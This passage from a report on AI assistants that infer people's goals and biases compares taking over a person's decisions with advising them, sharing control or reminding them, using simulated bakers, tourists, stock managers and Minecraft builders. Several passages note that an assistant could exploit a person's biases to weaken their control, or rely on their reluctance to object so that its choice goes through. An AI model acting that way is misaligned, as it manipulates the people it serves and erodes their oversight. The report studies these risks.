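Adding a constant to every reward under one explanation can also change which explanation looks worse, although it would not change the baker's behaviour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes comparing rewards with a fixed reference point, which removes the effect of such constants but not of the units.

The last row of the table doesn't depend on the units. It uses another option from Brown and colleagues, which measures a policy against the demonstrator's own performance. If B is true, 120 is the best order, so an assistant that must never do worse than the baker has to order exactly what she would have ordered. This makes the assistant safe in that sense, but it only saves her the trouble of ordering.

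In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of caution on 100 random grids of 64 squares. A simulated expert with no systematic bias gave five demonstrations of five steps each, and the learner knew the expert's β. They compared planning for the average reward with planning for the worst 10% of cases, under three inference methods. ValueWalk, a slow sampling method, was the reference for the true posterior. QVIRL is their own faster approximation, and AVRIL is an older one. In the table, 0 is the score of random actions and 100 is the best possible score under the true reward.

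| Inference method | Plans for | Score under the true reward | Average score over the reference posterior | Average score in its worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average reward | 75 | 112 | 60 |
| ValueWalk | Worst 10% | 76 | 108 | 62 |
| QVIRL | Average reward | 71 | 106 | 49 |
| QVIRL | Worst 10% | 67 | 90 | 50 |
| AVRIL | Average reward | −22 | 5 | −86 |
| AVRIL | Worst 10% | 37 | 27 | 14 |

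Caution helped little with the two better methods, ValueWalk and QVIRL. It raised the score in the worst cases by one or two points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered the average by 4 points for ValueWalk and 17 for QVIRL. It helped much more with AVRIL, whose posterior was far too confident, since its 90% ranges contained the true reward only 52% of the time. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that caution may be most useful when the inference has gone wrong, which can easily happen when an assistant has the wrong model of someone's biases.

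De Peuter and Kaski note that an assistant acting in someone's place has to be more cautious than one giving advice, because the person can't stop it from making a bad decision. But their own "IRL + automation" baseline plans for the average reward. Making it more cautious would have a drawback, because a cautious assistant tends to stay away from places the demonstrations didn't cover, even if the person was on the way to one of them. In Bajgar and colleagues' grids, the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. The policy that was best under the true reward did not avoid the other squares, and it scored −4 in the worst 10% of cases, far below any of the policies planned with ValueWalk or QVIRL.

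## How taking over compares with advising the person or sharing control

Once the assistant takes over, nobody checks its decisions. If it orders 114 loaves for a baker who needed 120, she finds out when she runs short. If the assistant had suggested 114 and left the order to her, she could have corrected the number. In experiments with simulated people, De Peuter and Kaski compared taking over with giving advice and with mixtures of the two. Advice did better unless the person had little time to spend on the task.

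### What the handover gives up

"IRL + automation" first learns without helping the person, then takes over and stops learning. De Peuter and Kaski add that the learning is not directed at the decisions the assistant will have to make. It may observe a tourist choosing between museums for thirty steps when its decisions will depend on how much the tourist will pay for admission.

An assistant that only watches also can't test its explanations. If the baker never slips, watching her will never show whether she is an optimist (explanation A) or a realist who hates to miss a sale (explanation B). The assistant could find out by asking whether she would rather order 102 loaves or 140. Under A, she believes that 102 would cost her 22.0 a day and 140 would cost her 23.3, so she picks 102. Under B, the costs are 46.2 and 41.1, so she picks 140. Watching wouldn't reveal this preference, because she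 would never place either order herself.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use questions to learn what demonstrations leave unclear. A person who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. Their method detects which aspects of the task the demonstrations covered badly and treats the reward parameters for those aspects as unknown. It then asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in those aspects, and explains what to look at. In simulations with few questions, it did up to 30.8% better than the standard way of choosing questions. In a study with real users, targeting the questions and explaining them each significantly improved the inferred reward.

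### Advice the person can turn down

In De Peuter and Kaski's advice method, the person stays in charge and the assistant suggests one action at each step. The simulated person first picks an action a by softmax choice, then switches to the suggested action a′ with probability

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ × [Q̂(a′) − Q̂(a)]))

Q̂ is the value of an action as the person sees it, biases included. The parameter β₂ sets how reliably they compare the two actions. In the day trip, β₂ is ten times the β of their first choice, because judging one suggestion is easier than finding a good action among many. A simulated tourist who would pick the better of two sights only 60% of the time when choosing between them would switch to it 98% of the time when the assistant suggested it.

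The assistant learns from each response by Bayes' rule, as it would from any other action. To plan its advice, it combines its model of the person with its model of the task:

P(s′ | s, a′) = Σ P(a | s, a′, θ, ω) × P(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over the actions a that the person might take after hearing the suggestion. For each simulated future, the planner draws one combination of θ and ω from the posterior and computes how a person with those values would react. The value it computes for a suggestion can therefore depend partly on what the response would reveal about the person, which can be a lot if only some people would accept the suggestion but is nothing if everyone would.

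The baker's case shows both the benefit and the drawback of letting the person refuse. Suppose the assistant considers A and B equally likely and suggests 114 loaves, and that she always chooses the order she expects to cost less. If B is true, she correctly judges that 114 would cost her 32.0 a day instead of 30.5, and keeps to 120. If A is true, 114 would cut her actual cost from 23.3 to 19.7. But she expects more customers than will come, so she thinks it would raise her cost from 16.0 to 16.7, and she again keeps to 120. The advice therefore changes nothing in either case. An assistant that took over and ordered 114 would save her 3.6 a day under A and cost her 1.5 a day under B.

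Advice can easily correct random slips and point out options the person overlooked. It is less effective against a bias that also distorts how the person judges the advice.

### Letting the person step in

In partial automation, the assistant acts by default but can hand a single step back to the person when it is unsure. The person takes that step without advice, and the assistant learns from what they do. De Peuter and Kaski included this method to represent earlier work on assistance games.

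*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as a two-player game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the person knows the reward parameters ω. The assistant isn't separately instructed to learn them, but it can't get much reward without doing so. It therefore learns while it acts, and it has a reason to wait or test a guess whenever the information is worth the delay.

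Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced these games, which the latter called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Shah, Freire and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that if the person follows a fixed policy, the assistant's side of the game becomes an ordinary decision problem with one hidden quantity, ω. According to De Peuter and Kaski, all three groups assume that the assistant already knows everything else that determines the person's policy, including any biases. In De Peuter and Kaski's version of partial automation, the assistant also infers θ.

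Çelikok and colleagues give the person a veto instead. The assistant announces an action, which goes ahead unless the person overrides it, and overriding takes some effort. Their simulated person overrides only if the action seems to lose them more than the effort of overriding would. In their version of Evans and colleagues' cafe and donut story, a self-driving car takes a detour of two extra steps to avoid the donut store. The person may allow this because saving two steps isn't worth the effort of taking the wheel.

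The same arrangement could help the baker. Suppose objecting is as much trouble to her as ten leftover loaves, and the assistant announces an order of 100. Under A, she thinks this order will cost her 7.4 more than her own, so she lets it stand, and her actual cost falls from 23.3 to 16.0. Under B, it would cost her 19.8 more, so she overrides it. The assistant also learns from her response which explanation is true. But this works only if the trouble of objecting is equivalent to between 7.4 and 19.8 leftover loaves, and it bypasses her judgement by relying on her reluctance to object.

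### Planning a day trip

De Peuter and Kaski's first experiment (2022) had 75 runs, each with a new simulated tourist and a new set of 100 sights, from which the tourist planned a trip of up to 12 hours. About half of the tourists had the anchoring bias, so they only considered adding sights close to their current route. De Peuter and Kaski compared the methods by the value of the trip after a given number of interactions, where an interaction is one action by the tourist or one answer to a question.

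De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with an unassisted tourist, "IRL + automation", partial automation and a method that asks questions before taking over. In each question, the tourist chose between two trips, and the method selected the questions to be as informative as possible. De Peuter and Kaski also tested a hybrid that could give advice or change the trip directly.

Advice produced significantly better trips than all four of these alternatives from 18 interactions onwards, and the hybrid did so from 8. Advice starts slowly because the trip begins empty and changes only when the tourist acts, by one sight at a time. An assistant that takes over can build a complete trip however little it has seen.

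The hybrid could also get round the anchoring bias. It added sights itself before making its first suggestion, so the route was longer and more of the remaining sights were close enough to it. Biased tourists accepted the hybrid's first suggestion significantly more often than the first suggestion from the assistant that only advised.

In a second version with 50 runs, no simulated tourist had the anchoring bias, and the assistant knew this. Advice then beat the alternatives after 9 interactions, compared with 18 in the main experiment, and being able to change the trip directly gave the hybrid no significant advantage. So the bias did obstruct advice in the main experiment, but the assistant overcame it with more interactions.

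De Peuter and Kaski also tested one adviser that assumed no tourist was anchored and another that assumed every tourist was. After 11 interactions, both did significantly worse than the adviser that inferred the bias. Inferring the bias made little difference before then, because there were still good sights close to the route.

Two details of the set-up favoured the methods that took over, but advice still did better. First, the simulated tourists answered questions according to the true value of each trip, with random errors but no anchoring, so the method that asked questions received unbiased answers. Second, when De Peuter and Kaski counted every change to the trip, whoever made it, they let "IRL + automation" learn from 30 of the tourist's actions before the count began. It led at first, but advice overtook it after about 10 changes.

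### Managing the stock

The second experiment had 20 runs of the 50-step stock-keeping task. About half of the simulated managers misjudged mean demand by roughly one standard deviation or more. De Peuter and Kaski left out the method that asks questions because it would need the manager's time before the task began. For "IRL + automation", they report the score for handing over after 10 steps, which was the best of the handover times they tried.

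The table gives the average total reward, with later rewards discounted. The last column gives the share of the possible gain, which is the improvement over the unassisted manager divided by the improvement from an assistant that knows the true reward function and takes over at the start.

| Method | Average reward | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted manager | 123.7 | 0% |
| Partial automation | 163.1 | 62% |
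| IRL + automation, handover after 10 steps | 165.6 | 66% |
| Advice, assuming pessimism (θ = −1) | 173.3 | 78% |
| Advice + automation (the hybrid) | 175.0 | 80% |
| Advice, assuming no bias (θ = 0) | 175.5 | 81% |
| Advice, assuming optimism (θ = 1) | 179.9 | 88% |
| Advice, inferring the bias | 185.5 | 97% |
| Takeover with the true reward function | 187.6 | 100% |

The standard errors range from 7.6 to 11.7, which is large compared with most of the differences between methods. But every method helped the same 20 simulated managers, so De Peuter and Kaski could compare the methods within each run. In that comparison, advice that inferred the bias did significantly better than the unassisted manager, both kinds of automation, the hybrid and the three versions that assumed a bias.

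Partial automation never consulted the manager in this task, so the assistant earned its 163.1 from its prior alone. Watching the manager for ten steps and inferring their reward added only 2.5.

The inference itself was probably worth more than the net gain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first ten steps carry about 24% of the total weight. If rewards come in evenly, the unassisted manager earned about 30 in those steps and the assistant earned about 136 in the other forty. Over those forty steps, an assistant acting on its prior would have earned about 124, and one that knew the true reward about 142. Observing the manager for ten steps closed about two thirds of that gap. But leaving the manager unaided during those steps lost about 10 in reward compared with acting on the prior from the start, which cancelled most of the benefit. These estimates are rough because they ignore the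 stock that the assistant inherits. An adviser avoids this trade-off because it can help from the first step.

Partial automation may have failed to consult the manager because it planned at most four steps ahead. Giving a step to a biased manager would have lost reward, and the plan left only three later steps in which the information might make up for that loss.

The ranking also depends on how much work the manager is willing to do. When De Peuter and Kaski limited the number of decisions the manager made, taking over immediately using only the prior was best when that number was low. The hybrid was best from 19 decisions, and advice overtook it only when the manager made all 50. The prior was unusually good, though, because the assistant used the same distributions that the experimenters had drawn the managers from. A designer would have to guess the distributions for real people.

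Surprisingly, the hybrid scored lower than advice over the whole task, even though it could have given exactly the same advice. With perfect planning, the extra options could not have lowered its average reward. Either these options made good plans harder to find in a limited search, or the assistant sometimes acted directly on a wrong belief that a manager would have corrected.

Inferring the bias, rather than assuming a fixed value, increased the adviser's reward by between 5.6 and 12.2. De Peuter and Kaski did not repeat this test for an assistant that takes over. A wrong assumption could be more harmful there, because the manager could no longer reject the resulting decisions. Even the adviser that assumed every manager was a pessimist had a higher average reward than "IRL + automation", which inferred the bias.

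### Why advice did better

The adviser learned slightly more about the simulated people than the other methods did, but De Peuter and Kaski consider the difference too small to explain its lead. They think it led mainly because people know what they want and ignore bad suggestions, whereas an assistant that has taken over carries out its bad decisions. With a limited number of particles, every method was sometimes wrong about what the person wanted.

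However, the experiments assumed this ability. The simulated people followed a switching rule that made them reject bad advice, and the assistant planned with the same rule. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, by Dieckow and Murena (2026), lists mistrust, misunderstanding, preference and incapability as reasons people may not follow a suggestion. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that some biases could also make people accept bad advice. An assistant could allow for such a bias only if its model of the person included it.

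"IRL + automation" had the same advantage, since its model of how people plan and err was also correct. De Peuter and Kaski did not test any method with a wrong model of the person, and they think a perfect model of a real person is unlikely. Errors in the model would probably lower both scores. If the assistant's model of how a person plans is wrong, it will infer the wrong reward. After a handover it will act on that reward, while a person who receives advice can refuse it. An error in the model of how people respond to advice would lower only the adviser's score.

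The 97% figure also suggests that the simulated managers' biases seldom made them refuse a useful suggestion. The baker refuses advice because her only error is a wrong forecast, and she uses that same forecast to judge the advice. The managers also made random slips and looked only two steps ahead, and a suggestion can correct those errors even if the manager remains an optimist. People whose errors come mostly from bias would probably gain less from advice.

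### When taking over is worth it

Advice earned 19.9 more than "IRL + automation" in the stock-keeping task, but the manager had to make 50 decisions instead of 10, so the gain was about 0.5 for each extra decision. For comparison, selling one unit of the most profitable product earned 1. If the manager would give up more than 0.5 to avoid considering a suggestion and making a decision, taking over after ten steps is better. By the same reasoning, taking over at once is better still if the manager would give up more than 0.25 to avoid each of those ten steps.

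Taking over is also the surest way to stop a bias from blocking a good action. The optimistic baker would refuse an order of 100 however often the assistant suggested it, because she thinks it would raise her daily cost from 16.0 to 23.3. An assistant that has correctly inferred her optimism can place the order itself, but it is hard to know whether the inference is correct.

Advice required more computation too. In the 2022 experiments, it used over three hours of processor time per stock-keeping run, or nearly four minutes per suggestion, while "IRL + automation" used about 70 minutes for the inference and one takeover. In the day-trip experiment, the adviser used about 20 minutes per interaction.

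Keeping the person in charge does not remove every risk either, because an assistant can also use an accurate model of someone's biases against them. De Peuter and Kaski warn that it could exploit those biases to weaken the person's control, through advice as well as other methods.

### Suggestions that are hard to judge

An adviser needs the person to be able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. This is difficult if a suggestion changes a lot at once. A programmer may reject a complete rewrite that would improve the code because checking it would take all day, yet accept a small correction. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this by adding a cost of evaluation to the switching rule:

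P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [gain − ρ × d²]))

The gain is how much the person prefers the proposed state to the current one, and d is the number of steps between the two. The parameter ρ sets how quickly changes become harder to judge as they get larger. It belongs to θ because it affects how the person decides, not what they want.

In the main simulation, the assistant can make five proposals to bring a simulated person from a starting point to one of four goals, without knowing which goal the person prefers. A short corridor leads from the start to a junction with four branches. With ρ = 0.3, the preferred goal is worth 9.5 more than the start, but it is six steps away, so the penalty for judging it is 10.8. If β = 1, the person accepts a proposal to go there only 21% of the time. From the junction, the same goal is worth 8 more than the person's current position and the penalty is only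 4.8, so they accept 96% of the time. An assistant that accounts for this can propose the junction first.

Zhu and colleagues' planner looks two proposals ahead and accounts for evaluation costs. Over 200 runs with ρ = 0.3, it reached the preferred goal 51.5% of the time. Two planners that also accounted for these costs but looked only one proposal ahead succeeded 21.5% and 20.0% of the time. A planner that had complete information about the person succeeded 99% of the time. With ρ = 0.18, the two-proposal planner did no better than the one-proposal planners, because people could judge distant proposals well enough. It also had no clear advantage when the corridor itself was worth a lot to the person.

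A rejected proposal can still be useful. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the person will probably reject the proposal that reveals most about ρ. In one of their examples (β = 1, ρ = 0.5, and gain equal to distance), the person would accept a proposal two steps away half the time. The most informative proposal is about three steps away, and the person would accept it only 18% of the time.

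A second simulation let the assistant make only two proposals. It could suggest one of two goals immediately, or first test the person's preference with a less valuable proposal. Zhu and colleagues' planner always tested first and reached the preferred goal 81.5% of the time. A planner that looked equally far ahead but didn't account for what the first response would reveal did so 55.5% of the time. The average value of the outcome rose much less, from 4.54 to 4.73, because the preferred goal was worth 5 to the person and the other was worth 4.

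When a suggestion is too hard for the person to judge, their veto protects them less and takes more effort to use. This strengthens the case for taking over if the assistant has good evidence about what the person wants. Without that evidence, the assistant would be making large changes that nobody can check.

### Reminding the person instead of deciding for them

Sometimes the assistant can correct the cause of an error and leave the decision to the person. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) study a simulated person who sees an object in a side room, walks to a junction and has to turn towards the matching object. At each step, the person forgets each sighting with probability θ. A person with θ = 0.4 looks at the object several times before leaving, one with θ = 0.7 goes back to check, and one with θ = 1 guesses.

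The assistant was given the person's goal and had to infer only their forgetfulness. Its average error in θ fell by 90% between the first and 45th steps, and was about 0.009 after 100 steps. But those steps covered several attempts at the same task, whereas "IRL + automation" infers from the beginning of only one.

Zhu and colleagues then let the assistant choose between saying nothing, reminding the person of something they had seen, and suggesting an action. Reminders carried a small penalty and suggestions a larger one. The assistant learned to mostly say nothing to people with good memories. It gave moderately forgetful people more reminders and suggestions, and relied more on suggestions for people who would forget a reminder at once. The simulated people always believed reminders, but followed a suggestion only if they were unsure what to do. These results show which kind of help the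 assistant chose, but not how much it improved people's performance.

A reminder corrects what the person believes and then lets them act on their own goals. The assistant could do the same for the baker by showing her the sales records. If she accepted that mean demand is 100, she would order the right number of loaves whichever explanation is correct, and the assistant would not need to know how much she minds a missed sale.

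### A trial with real players

In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistance game with real people in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The player has a particular house in mind, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. Both gain 1 point for every correct change and lose 1 for every wrong one, whoever makes it. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, far too many to consider one at a time.

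PPO, a standard learning method, failed at this task. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing what the player wants from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. The assistant then uses both predictions to search through possible futures and choose its action. It updates its predictions after every move, so it keeps learning what the player wants while it helps.

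Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with a simulated player. To make this player, they recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, trained a program to imitate them, and combined it with planning so that it built at a realistic speed. When helping the simulated player with new houses, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and reduced them only to 241.

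In the trial with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

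Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had placed several wrong blocks and the player broke one or two of them, it removed others as well. An assistant that has taken over for good never gets such corrections. The trial did not measure how much they help, because it had no version in which the assistant watched for a while and then finished the house alone. It also didn't test whether an assistant can infer an individual's biases. AssistanceZero learned from one model of how people build, and Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants their goal, the finished house, as a transparent blueprint in the game.
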